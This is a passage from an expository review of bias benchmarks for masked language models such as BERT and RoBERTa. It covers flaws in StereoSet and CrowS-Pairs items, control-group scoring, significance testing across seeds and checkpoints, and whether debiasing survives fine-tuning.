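"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from an item that StereoSet labels a test of racial bias. The item begins with someone who likes "Norweigan salmon". The model then chooses between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team.

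The 3% for CrowS-Pairs comes from a strict standard, since any fault, however small, disqualified a pair. Nangia and colleagues had earlier asked crowdworkers to validate samples of both datasets, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs sample passed, compared with 62% for StereoSet. Those workers had an easier task, which was to judge whether a stereotype was present, which sentence was more stereotypical, and whether only the group had changed. A pair needed three of six votes to pass, and one of the six came from the pair's own writer. Random voting would have passed 23% of pairs. The audit's sample is small, but even allowing for sampling error, the share of faultless pairs in CrowS-Pairs is probably below 9%.

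Some of these faults only add noise, but others push the score in one direction. A model that has learned what "poor" means should always rate the first version of the sentence about Vince as more likely, and the test counts that as the stereotypical choice. If a tenth of the pairs were like this and the model chose the stereotypical version in half of the rest, it would score 55. Bringing that score down to 50 would make the model worse at English without making it any fairer.

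Nangia and colleagues have since warned on the dataset's web page that CrowS-Pairs "may not be a good indicator" of social bias. Researchers still use it, partly because others do. *RobustDebias*, for example, mentions the noise in the data but includes the test, citing its "continued widespread use".

### A partial repair

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, translated the dataset into French and corrected three kinds of fault along the way. They then made the same corrections in the English version:

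- In 22 pairs, the sentences differed by an extra word that didn't change the meaning, such as "pretending" in one and "acting" in the other.
- In 64 pairs, a second change did alter the meaning. One sentence claimed that women always get into situations, and the other that men don't always do so.
- In 64 pairs, the two groups belonged to different categories. Bob "was denied because he was poor" in one sentence and because he was white in the other, so the revision replaced "white" with "rich".

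These corrections affect at most 150 pairs, a tenth of the dataset. Névéol and colleagues also removed pairs too closely tied to American culture, and found that the scores of English models hardly changed on the revised version. The stable scores are weak evidence that the test is valid, because the revision left most pairs unchanged, including those with the deeper faults that the audit found.

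Volunteers also sorted the translated sentences by type of bias. Only half of their judgments matched the original category, and 18% found no bias at all. One such sentence says that Marie was scared of a spider and shrieked, which could simply be true of Marie. Névéol and colleagues defend such sentences because a consistent preference across many of them would still be evidence of bias.

### Does the model prefer the same word for men?

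Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) argue in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* that the scoring methods would be unreliable even with perfect data, because they lack control groups. For example, StereoSet counts a stereotype if a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" in a sentence about women, even though the model may also prefer "lazy" in the same sentence about men.

To test whether StereoSet measures social bias, they swapped the groups in its fill-in items. For example, "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" became a sentence in which boys are softer than girls. They checked the 250 swapped gender items by hand and made a filtered set of 147, leaving out items that were about something other than gender, such as the age of grandmothers. For race and profession, a program replaced the group in each item with ten others chosen at random. They also wrote 142 Slovak items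 about the stereotype that men are more competent than women.

Each item's score is the log probability of the stereotypical word minus that of the anti-stereotypical word. The table gives results for RoBERTa-base and, in the last row, a Slovak model.

| Items | Stereotypical word preferred, original group | Stereotypical word preferred, control group | Correlation between the two scores | "Stereotypical" items that score higher for the control group |
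|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 64% | 0.95 | 39% |
| Gender, filtered | 68% | 60% | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 61% | 58% | 0.92 | 43% |
| Profession | 64% | 58% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Slovak gender | 81% | 78% | 0.97 | 47% |

The model mostly scores the same word higher whichever group the sentence mentions. In the last column, for between 30% and 47% of the items that count as evidence of a stereotype, the model favors the "stereotypical" word more strongly when the sentence is about the other group.

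Word frequency explains part of the shared preference. The item scores correlated with how much more common the stereotypical word was in Google's collection of scanned books, at 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Frequency therefore accounts for roughly 8% to 17% of the variation (the squared correlations), so most of the preference must have other causes, such as how well each word fits the rest of the sentence.

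For gender, BERT-base scored 66% with the original groups and 63% on the controls, which swap the groups. A score of 50% is usually read as unbiased, so the original score is 16 points above that mark, and 13 of those points remain after the swap.

### Reversing the stereotype in CrowS-Pairs

CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so Pikuliak and colleagues kept the groups and changed the claim about them. If a model scores "Women don't know how to drive" above the same sentence about men because of a stereotype, that preference should weaken or reverse when the sentences say that women and men do know how to drive.

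They made 66 negated pairs. A positive score favours the stereotypical group. After negation, RoBERTa's mean score fell from 0.32 to 0.28, and BERT's rose from 0.49 to 0.63. Each mean is uncertain by about 0.3, but the change is known to within about 0.16 because the original and negated scores are closely correlated (0.88 for BERT). A large fall in BERT's score is therefore unlikely.

Models of this size are known to handle negation badly. The scoring method may not be at fault for that, but it is still a problem for the test, because CrowS-Pairs contains many negated sentences. In another 65 pairs, Pikuliak and colleagues changed a meaningful word instead, for example replacing "drive" with "cook". BERT's mean then fell from 0.70 to 0.42 and RoBERTa's from 0.26 to 0.03. Both means moved in the right direction, but BERT still favoured the sentences about the stereotyped group.

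The CrowS-Pairs sum covers every shared word, including punctuation, so changing one word leaves most of it intact and a strong correlation is expected. Pikuliak and colleagues tried scoring only the word that carries the trait, using StereoSet's sentences because each has a single such word. RoBERTa's mean score was 0.086 for stereotypical traits and −0.099 for the opposite ones, and the correlation between the two dropped from 0.52 to 0.14. This suggests that comparing groups is sound and that much of the problem comes from the irrelevant words in the sum.

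### A score from four sentences

Pikuliak and colleagues' proposed replacement needs two groups and two traits, and so four sentences. With $w_s$ and $w_a$ as the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, $t_o$ as the sentence about the original group, and $t_c$ as the sentence about the control group, the score is

$$f = \log\frac{p(w_s \mid t_o)}{p(w_a \mid t_o)} - \log\frac{p(w_s \mid t_c)}{p(w_a \mid t_c)}$$

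If a word is more probable for both groups by the same factor, that factor cancels. Two examples with invented numbers show the difference this makes:

| Item | Stereotypical word is more probable by a factor of: original group | Control group | StereoSet's verdict | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls are soft or determined | 4 | 2 | Stereotypical | 0.69 |
| Women are lazy or diligent | 3 | 4 | Stereotypical | −0.29 |

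In the second item, the model prefers "lazy" for both groups, but more strongly for men.

BERT's mean $f$ for gender was 0.14, with a 95% interval of ±0.05, so the odds of the stereotypical word were on average about 15% higher for the group the stereotype is about. RoBERTa's means were 0.18 for gender, 0.10 for race and 0.25 for profession. The published intervals for race and profession are too narrow because they were calculated as if the ten copies of each item were independent, but even intervals three times as wide would exclude zero.

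The new score, $f$, and the old ones all indicate bias in the English models, but often in different items. For BERT, $f$ had the same sign as StereoSet's own score in only 54% of the gender items, and the same sign as the CrowS-Pairs formula in 61%.

Pikuliak and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement also has weaknesses. Results for Slovak sentences about what women and men know how to do often flipped when the verb changed from the present to the past tense. It is hard to write four sentences that all sound natural, and a randomly chosen control group may be subject to the same stereotype, as Sudan may be for an item about Ethiopia. The score also depends on only two words from the vocabulary, both chosen by the item's writer. For the Slovak model, the mean was 0.035 ± 0.040, too uncertain to show a bias in either direction.

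### Why should 50 mean unbiased?

Nangia and colleagues reasoned that a model without American stereotypes should prefer each sentence in a pair half the time. That holds only if nothing except the stereotype gives one sentence an advantage, and the control groups show that this isn't true of StereoSet. If swapping women and men simply reverses the stereotype, BERT's neutral point on those 250 gender items is between 63 and 66, so a debiased model that scored 50 would have moved well past neutral.

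Even without that problem, the right score depends on the alternative to the stereotype. Pikuliak and colleagues point out that an anti-stereotype can be a neutral statement, such as "All women are people". A good model should choose that statement nearly every time and score close to 0. The anti-stereotype can also be an insult to the other group. A model that chose the insult to women in half the items and the insult to men in the other half would score 50, but few people would call it unbiased.

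Blodgett and colleagues found that neither dataset comes with an explanation for the target score of 50 or has items balanced to make that target appropriate. Some anti-stereotypes in StereoSet are worse than the stereotype. For example, one item about Ethiopian children offers "save" and "kill". The percentage also counts a remark about a horse as much as a slur, and it doesn't show whether the model would be likely to produce either sentence in a pair.

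### Templates, vectors and agreement between tests

SEAT doesn't use the 50 mark, but its scores depend heavily on choices unrelated to the model. Delobelle and colleagues compared ways of turning a word into a vector by computing SEAT scores for 20 random sets of professions with each method. Scores from methods based on the word's own vector agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.90. Scores from the original SEAT method, which uses the classification token in a template, had correlations of only 0.45 to 0.59 with the others. Switching from one kind of vector to the other can therefore change which sets of professions appear most biased, even when the model stays the same.

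They then compared whole tests, using the scores of five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base, DistilBERT and a multilingual BERT. Three variants of SEAT ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89. The template score of Kurita and colleagues correlated negatively with all three variants. The correlations between CrowS-Pairs and the other four tests ranged from 0.03 to 0.94.

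Five models are too few to settle how well the tests agree. With five data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so most of these correlations are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. The experiment on vectors gives stronger evidence because it uses 20 sets of words and a single model. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding tests that depend directly on vectors, except possibly the SEAT variant that uses the target word's own vector. They also recommend testing the applications built on a model.

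### Evidence of bias, but not of its absence

The tests still have some value. In all seven English models that Pikuliak and colleagues tried, the gender items scored higher for the original groups than for the controls. Among items that scored as anti-stereotypical on StereoSet, about half or more (50% to 64% for RoBERTa) scored as even more anti-stereotypical for the control group. Random differences between the original and control versions would not produce such a consistent pattern, so some of the signal comes from the groups. Pairing nearly identical sentences also makes it possible to measure small preferences, which *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls a major strength of CrowS-Pairs.

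A clear difference between a group and its control is evidence that the model links the group to that trait. A score above 50 without a control is weaker evidence, because controls often score above 50 too.

Finding no difference proves much less. The items cover only the stereotypes that American crowdworkers wrote down, and Blodgett and colleagues found little analysis of which stereotypes these are, or of stereotypes about combined identities such as Black women. Opposite biases can cancel in an average, and faulty items can hide a real preference. The tests can also miss an overall leaning towards one gender, as they did in the models that Drechsel and Herbold biased on purpose. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) adds that neither StereoSet nor CrowS-Pairs has correct answers for checking a model's competence. A model could therefore lose the ability to use relevant facts about a person and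 still look neutral. Delobelle and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof that a model is unbiased.

### What a fall in the score can mean

Debiasing can lower a stereotype score by weakening the link between a group and a trait, and most papers claim that this is what happens. It can also lower the score by changing how probable certain words are in general. Further training on Wikipedia, for example, could make "lazy" less probable whoever the sentence is about. Damage to the model's language ability can lower the score too, as earlier sections explained.

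Also scoring the control sentences helps distinguish the first case from the second. The "before" column below uses BERT's results on the gender items, and the two methods are hypothetical.

| | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original groups | 66 | 60 | 64 |
| Control groups | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary before-and-after table would show only the first row, where Method A improves the score by six points and Method B by two. But only Method B removes the difference between the groups, which Method A leaves unchanged. The differences in this example are also only three points, and with 250 items the 95% interval around each score is about six points either way.

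## How large must a change in score be to count as an effect?

The six-point margin accounts only for chance variation in which sentences the test contains. Pretraining BERT again with a new seed also changes the score, as does repeating the debiasing method on the same checkpoint. How large a change must be to count as an effect depends on which of these three sources of variation the claim must hold across.

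### Chance in the choice of test sentences

In the CrowS-Pairs gender results from Meade and colleagues, unmodified BERT prefers the stereotypical sentence in 150 of 262 pairs, or 57.25%. If these pairs are a random sample of the pairs that crowdworkers might have written, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5725 \times 0.4275}{262}} = 0.031$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 6.0 percentage points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 63. For the 105 religion pairs, the margin is more than 9 points.

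After INLP the model prefers the stereotypical sentence in 134 pairs, and after CDA in 147. If each model had been scored on a different set of 262 pairs, the two scores would have to differ by about 8.5 points to be significantly different, and neither method would come close. Both models were scored on the same pairs, however, so a smaller difference can be significant. A pair that is hard to judge or badly written affects both scores, and much of that shared variation drops out of the difference. Requiring the two intervals not to overlap, as Drechsel and Herbold do, would take a change of about 12 points here, so it can miss real improvements.

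Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. It ignores every pair on which the two models agree. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that switch from the stereotypical sentence to the other one after debiasing, and $c$ the number that switch the opposite way. If the method has no systematic effect, each switch is equally likely to go in either direction, and $b - c$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. Dividing one by the other and squaring gives

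$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The change is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

INLP's net change is 150 − 134 = 16 pairs. Two invented sets of counts, both of which fit the published percentages, lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Few switches | Many switches |
|---|---|---|
| To the anti-stereotypical sentence ($b$) | 26 | 56 |
| To the stereotypical sentence ($c$) | 10 | 40 |
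| Net change | 16 | 16 |
| $\chi^2$ | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Significant? | Yes | No |

The same calculation gives the largest number of switches at which each method's result on BERT would still be significant:

| Method | Stereotypical pairs after debiasing | Net change | Significant only if the total number of switches is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 134 | 16 | 66 |
| SentenceDebias | 137 | 13 | 43 |
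| Self-Debias | 137 | 13 | 43 |
| Dropout | 145 | 5 | 5 |
| CDA | 147 | 3 | never |

INLP's improvement is significant if no more than a quarter of the pairs changed sides. Readers can't tell from the two percentages whether that happened, but anyone with the models' answers could quickly count the switches. CDA's change can't be significant, because even three switches in the same direction give only 9/3 = 3, which is below the threshold of 3.84. Dropout's change passes that threshold, but the threshold is an approximation that works badly for small counts. The exact probability of five switches all going the same way is 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 cutoff. At least six pairs have to switch, so no change below 2.3 points on this test can be significant.

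Meade and colleagues suspect that CrowS-Pairs scores vary so much between methods because the dataset is small. They give the example of SentenceDebias on GPT-2, which lowered the religion score from 62.86 to 35.24. That is a net change of 29 pairs out of 105, which would be significant even if all 105 had switched ($29^2/105 = 8.0$). Sampling error therefore can't explain this change. The method changed the model's preferences and left the score further from 50 than before, below it rather than above.

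Small tests also distort the results that do reach significance. Suppose a method truly improves the gender score by two points, and 20% of pairs switch. On 262 pairs, an improvement must then exceed five points to be significant, so any significant improvement would be at least two and a half times the true size. Card and colleagues call this a magnitude error, and note that such experiments can also get the direction wrong. With the same share of switches, a test would need about 3,900 pairs to detect a two-point improvement four times out of five, more than twice as many as CrowS-Pairs has across all its categories.

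Some debiasing research does use the test. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies it to machine translation, where a sentence counts as correct if its translation has the right gender. Debiasing the word vectors at the encoder's input gave $p = 5 \times 10^{-10}$, while debiasing those at the decoder's input and output gave $p = 0.016$ and $p = 0.014$, respectively. Because the statistic squares the difference, readers need the scores as well as the p-value to see whether accuracy rose or fell.

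### Pretraining the model again

A significant result on McNemar's test applies only to the checkpoint tested. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT-base and BERT-large five times each, changing only the seed and doing no debiasing. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the stereotype score over each model's five runs.

| Test | Items | BERT-base | BERT-large |
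|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 262 | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 516 | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 55.9 ± 2.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| StereoSet, gender | 496 | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| StereoSet, race | 1,938 | 54.8 ± 1.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 |
| StereoSet, religion | 156 | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 3.3 |

With a standard deviation of 2.5, two untreated BERT-base checkpoints would often differ by three or four points on CrowS-Pairs gender, and occasionally by seven. But that standard deviation is a rough estimate from only five runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.2. It also may not apply exactly to Meade and colleagues' scores, because Aribandi and colleagues used the original CrowS-Pairs formula and Meade and colleagues did not.

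On many items, three checkpoints scored one sentence higher and two scored the other higher. SEAT was even less stable. Effect sizes for the same test often differed in sign between seeds, and results were significant for only some seeds. Aribandi and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining optimizes word probabilities but does not directly constrain how sentence vectors lie relative to one another. The checkpoints performed almost identically in ordinary use. After fine-tuning, BERT-base classified the sentiment of film reviews with an accuracy of 91.2% ± 0.3, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the bias scores differed.

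StereoSet's combined score, ICAT, also varied, with a range of 3.35 points across another five BERT-large checkpoints that differed only in seed. That was more than the gap between the top six models on StereoSet's public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. The stereotype scores also varied more than the language modeling scores, which are closer to what pretraining optimizes.

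Averages over many items can hide further disagreement. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) scored 923 professions by dividing the probability of "he" by that of "she" in sentences such as "____ is a nurse". The scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between BERT runs with different seeds. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same average bias but different biases for individual professions.

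The score also depends on when pretraining stops. In the second half of RoBERTa's pretraining, when its prediction error had stopped improving, the standard deviation of a profession's score ranged from 21% of its mean for the most stable profession to 95% for the least stable. Dividing by a prior, as Kurita and colleagues recommend, added noise because the prior came from a single template and varied a lot between seeds.

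*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) applies a term from psychological testing, test-retest reliability, to the variation in bias scores between seeds. It argues that if scores differ widely between seeds, they reflect the seed more than the training text or the type of model. Earlier work it cites found highly consistent gender bias scores across seeds in static word vectors, so the instability isn't inevitable.

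It is harder to tell whether the seeds produce models with different biases or the tests measure the same bias badly. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small text generators with ten seeds at each of five sizes and also found that bias scores varied widely. They attribute this variation to unreliable tests, with too few items and too many poor ones, rather than to real differences in bias.

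The number of items can't fully explain the variation between BERT seeds. If every pair were a separate coin toss for each seed, the standard deviation between seeds would be at most $50/\sqrt{n}$ points. That limit is 3.1 for the gender pairs, above the observed 2.5, but 2.2 for the race pairs, less than half of the observed 4.7. Changing the seed must therefore shift many of the race pairs in the same direction. The checkpoints may differ in their racial stereotypes, or they may handle differently a few group words that recur across many pairs. Poor items could produce the second pattern, so van der Wal and colleagues may still be right about the quality of the test.

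### Running the debiasing method again

Most debiasing methods are themselves partly random. In their survey, Meade and colleagues trained the CDA and dropout models on 10% of Wikipedia with randomly masked words, and INLP on 10,000 randomly chosen sentences per class. Repeating a method on the same checkpoint shows how much this randomness affects the scores. Meade and colleagues report such repeats in an appendix, using three seeds for CDA and dropout. The table compares those results with the single runs in their main StereoSet tables.

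| Model and bias type | Method | Before | Single run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | CDA | 60.28 | 59.61 | 59.45 ± 0.16 |
| BERT, gender | Dropout | 60.28 | 60.66 | 60.27 ± 0.55 |
| BERT, religion | Dropout | 59.70 | 59.13 | 59.72 ± 0.59 |
| ALBERT, gender | CDA | 59.93 | 55.85 | 56.86 ± 1.39 |
| ALBERT, religion | Dropout | 60.32 | 57.15 | 54.71 ± 2.11 |

In the single runs, dropout slightly worsened BERT's gender score and slightly improved its religion score. Over three runs, both changes disappear. CDA's improvement of 0.83 points for gender is small but repeatable, at least on this checkpoint and these sentences. It could still reflect sampling error, because every run used the same sentences.

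CDA isn't always this steady. When Xie and Lukasiewicz fully fine-tuned BERT, the standard deviation between seeds on CrowS-Pairs gender (2.15 points) was larger than the average improvement (1.14). *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports similar swings for cognitive biases in text generators. With the same training data and three seeds, some models had bias scores near zero and others had much higher scores. Averages over the seeds were more dependable and correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model.

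### Twenty-five BERTs before and after CDA

Covering all of this variation requires many checkpoints, a treated copy of each, and a way to combine the uncertainties. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) supplied all three in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and released the checkpoints. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 TPU chips. They then trained each checkpoint for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped gender pronouns.

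The bias score came from Winogender, whose sentences pair a pronoun with one of 60 occupations. For each checkpoint, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers to decide whom a pronoun refers to, leaving BERT's weights frozen. They measured how strongly each occupation's result depended on the pronoun's gender, and correlated this with US employment statistics by gender. A correlation of 0 means the system's errors don't follow the occupations' real gender balance.

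Before CDA, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed at 62.6% ± 1.2. Some of the range in correlation comes from training the classifiers. The averages over each seed's five classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages over random groups of five drawn without regard to seed. Pretraining therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance in the per-seed averages.

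After CDA, the range was 0.0 to 0.4. The two ranges overlap, so a treated checkpoint can easily score higher than an untreated one, but most checkpoints improved on their own earlier scores. The mean fell from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p = 0.001$), and accuracy changed by less than half a point. The untreated checkpoints did not get 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so the result shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the drop came from the swaps.

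### Why variation between seeds doesn't cancel the result

A checkpoint that starts with an unusually high score tends to keep some of that excess after treatment. Subtracting one score from the other removes the part they share. If the scores before and after have standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_A$ across seeds, and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the change is

$$\sigma_{\text{change}}^2 = \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_B\,\sigma_A$$

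Aribandi and colleagues found a spread of 2.5 points between seeds for CrowS-Pairs gender. If that spread applies both before and after debiasing, the change in score varies between seeds by only 1.1 points when $\rho$ is 0.9, but by 3.5 when $\rho$ is 0. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a two-point improvement just because untreated checkpoints differ by more than that.

Sellam and colleagues give an example from outside bias research. They compared BERT after one million and two million pretraining steps on the task of judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%. The estimates for the two versions overlapped heavily, but their difference was nearly always positive ($p < 0.001$), and five seeds were enough to establish the improvement.

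Before-and-after tables usually cover only one checkpoint, so they can't be used to estimate $\rho$. The measured change is valid for that checkpoint, but another might improve twice as much or not at all.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Drechsel and Herbold's bootstrap resampled only the test results. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced, resamples the seeds too. For the comparison of the 25 checkpoints before and after CDA, it works as follows:

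1. Arrange the results in a grid with one row per occupation and one column per pretraining seed, averaging the five classifiers for each seed. Make one grid for the original models and one for the treated models.
2. Draw 25 seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
4. Compute the bias correlation for each drawn seed on the drawn occupations, and average over the seeds. Do this for both grids with the same draws, which keeps each treated checkpoint matched to its original.
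5. Subtract the original average from the treated one, and store the difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times.

The spread of the thousand differences shows how uncertain the average effect is. The p-value is the share of those differences that show no fall in bias, so 0.001 means about one in a thousand.

Sometimes there is no original to match. Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, to see whether this worked better than adding CDA at the end. For that comparison, they drew the seeds separately for each group of models but kept the same occupations for both. The mean correlation was 0.256 with CDA added at the end and 0.192 with CDA from the start. Whether the further fall looks significant depends on what they resampled:

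| Resampled | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds tests whether new pretraining runs would show the same advantage on exactly these 60 occupations, and they probably would. It is uncertain whether the advantage would hold if the occupations changed too. If the differences follow a bell curve, the first two p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 from the seeds and 0.04 from the occupations. Pretraining another 25 models would therefore reduce the uncertainty less than writing sentences for more occupations, which is also far cheaper. Training from scratch may still have an extra benefit, and 0.064 remains the best estimate of it.

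### What a single checkpoint can support

Variation between seeds distorts a comparison most when the two models come from separate pretraining runs. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of two untreated checkpoints, seed 0 and seed 1, and got average correlations of 0.368 and 0.571. The 0.203 gap is significant ($p = 0.009$) and larger than the average effect of CDA. If seed 1 were the "before" model and seed 0 the "after" model, a method that did nothing would appear to work better than CDA.

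When a method pretrains from scratch, a difference caused by the random seed can be mistaken for an effect of debiasing, because there is no earlier version of the same checkpoint to compare with. For example, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested a BERT-large that had CDA applied during pretraining. That model came from its own pretraining run, so its better scores could partly reflect its seed. Comparing scores from different papers carries the same risk if one group debiased the public BERT and another debiased its own checkpoint.

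Aribandi and colleagues advise practitioners to restrict their conclusions to the specific checkpoint they tested. This restriction matters little to a company that plans to use the public BERT, because the company only needs to know whether that model improved. To find out, it needs enough test items and either a few repetitions of the debiasing method or the exact debiased copy that was tested. To claim that a method reduces bias in BERT models in general, researchers need to score several checkpoints, each before and after debiasing. They can do this for BERT-base without pretraining anything, because Sellam and colleagues have released several checkpoints.

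## Do gains on bias tests carry over to fine-tuned applications?

A company that debiases the public BERT will usually fine-tune it next, for example to sort job applications. Fine-tuning can undo the debiasing, and the new training data has imbalances of its own. Researchers test whether an improvement lasts by fine-tuning the original and debiased models on the same task, then comparing how each treats different groups, such as women and men.

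### What the extrinsic measures count

The biography test compares a classifier's true positive rates for women and men in 28 occupations. Researchers summarize the 28 gaps in different ways, which can give different results. If a classifier recognizes 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, but 80% of female nurses and 60% of male ones, the signed gaps average zero and the absolute gaps average 20 points. Orgad and colleagues report both the sum of the absolute gaps and the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women. The correlation shows whether the gaps follow the stereotype, but not how large they are.

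Coreference tests check whether a system links a pronoun to the right person. In the WinoBias sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". The bias score is the system's F1 (a combination of precision and recall) on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes minus its F1 on sentences that go against them.

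Kaneko and colleagues also used two tests built on sentence pairs. In the similarity test, a fine-tuned system rates how similar 276 sentences such as "A man is walking" are to "A nurse is walking", then repeats the ratings with "A woman is walking". The test correlates the difference between the two ratings for each profession with the real share of women in that profession. In the inference test, which Kaneko and Bollegala also used on the orthogonality loss, the right answer is always "neutral". The score is the difference between the shares of neutral answers for female and male sentences, so a system that is wrong equally often for both genders scores zero.

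Tests of hate-speech and toxicity detectors usually compare false positive rates, meaning how often a detector flags harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim". All these measures are closer to real decisions than StereoSet is, but they aren't necessarily more reliable. In their audit, Blodgett and colleagues found faults in most of the WinoBias items they sampled.

### Lower test scores without fairer decisions

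Kaneko and colleagues still have the broadest comparison for masked language models. They debiased four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT separately with CDA, increased dropout and the orthogonality loss, which made 28 models including the originals. They scored the models with the StereoSet formula, the CrowS-Pairs formula and AULA, then fine-tuned them for occupation prediction, sentence similarity and inference.

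All three debiasing methods lowered bias on the three intrinsic measures. On the extrinsic measures, bias fell in the similarity task but often rose in occupation prediction and inference. The clearest case is BERT-base (the version that ignores capital letters), where the orthogonality loss improved all three intrinsic scores and worsened all three extrinsic ones.

Kaneko and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of measure at least rank the 28 models similarly. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each cell below gives $\tau$ before and after fine-tuning on the task's data, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

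| Extrinsic measure | StereoSet formula | CrowS-Pairs formula | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prediction | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53* / 0.38* | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30* / 0.17 |

The highest correlation, 0.53, means that the two measures rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. When the models were scored after fine-tuning, the correlation rose in only three of the nine cases, and only one value was still significant. Scoring at that stage should have helped, because the intrinsic test then reflects whatever the model learned from the task.

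These correlations are less precise than they look. Even if the 28 models were independent, $\tau$ would have to exceed about 0.26 to be significant, so many of the small values are consistent with a modest relationship. The models aren't independent, because they are seven originals with three variants each. A correlation across all 28 also mixes the effects of debiasing with differences between models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT. Comparing each debiased model directly with its original gives better evidence about before-and-after tables, although Kaneko and colleagues don't report repeating the fine-tuning runs to measure how much those differences vary by chance.

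### Where the bias comes from during fine-tuning

Kaneko and colleagues propose that debiased models relearn bias from both the texts and the labels of a task. The texts may contain hostile statements about a group or mention men far more often than women. The labels can introduce bias even when the texts are harmless. The sentences "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless as a pair, but if they are labelled so that the first implies the second, the model learns that nurses are women.

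As evidence for the first route, they counted gendered words in the three training sets:

| Training set | Examples | Feminine words | Masculine words | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 5,700 | 1,304 | 2,126 | −0.48 |
| Occupation prediction | 251,000 | 20,720 | 35,412 | −0.53 |
| Inference | 392,700 | 55,588 | 139,575 | −0.91 |

After debiasing and fine-tuning, more models had a higher bias score than their originals when the training set was more male-dominated. However, the more male-dominated training sets were also larger, and Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the similarity task did less damage because it required less training. Three tasks are too few to tell whether the gender imbalance or the amount of training explains the pattern. Kaneko and colleagues also attribute what models learn from the texts to training on masked words, but they fine-tuned their models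 only to predict labels. In that setup, an imbalance in the texts can affect the weights only through its relationship with the labels, for instance if "she" appears mostly in biographies labeled "nurse".

They also saved BERT-base and RoBERTa-large every 500 training steps, up to 5,500, and found that extrinsic bias rose during fine-tuning in both the original and the debiased versions. Some rise is inevitable, because a classifier that has barely begun to train guesses occupations almost at random and so does equally badly for women and men. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the debiased models relearned their bias. Comparing the two versions at the same step is more informative, and the debiased version was sometimes the more biased one, even early in training.

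Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, provide stronger evidence that the task's data matters, because they varied the pretrained model much more drastically. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on biographies with the pronouns removed. In some versions they first applied SentenceDebias at up to 50 times the normal strength, and in others they added random noise to the word vectors or skipped pretraining.

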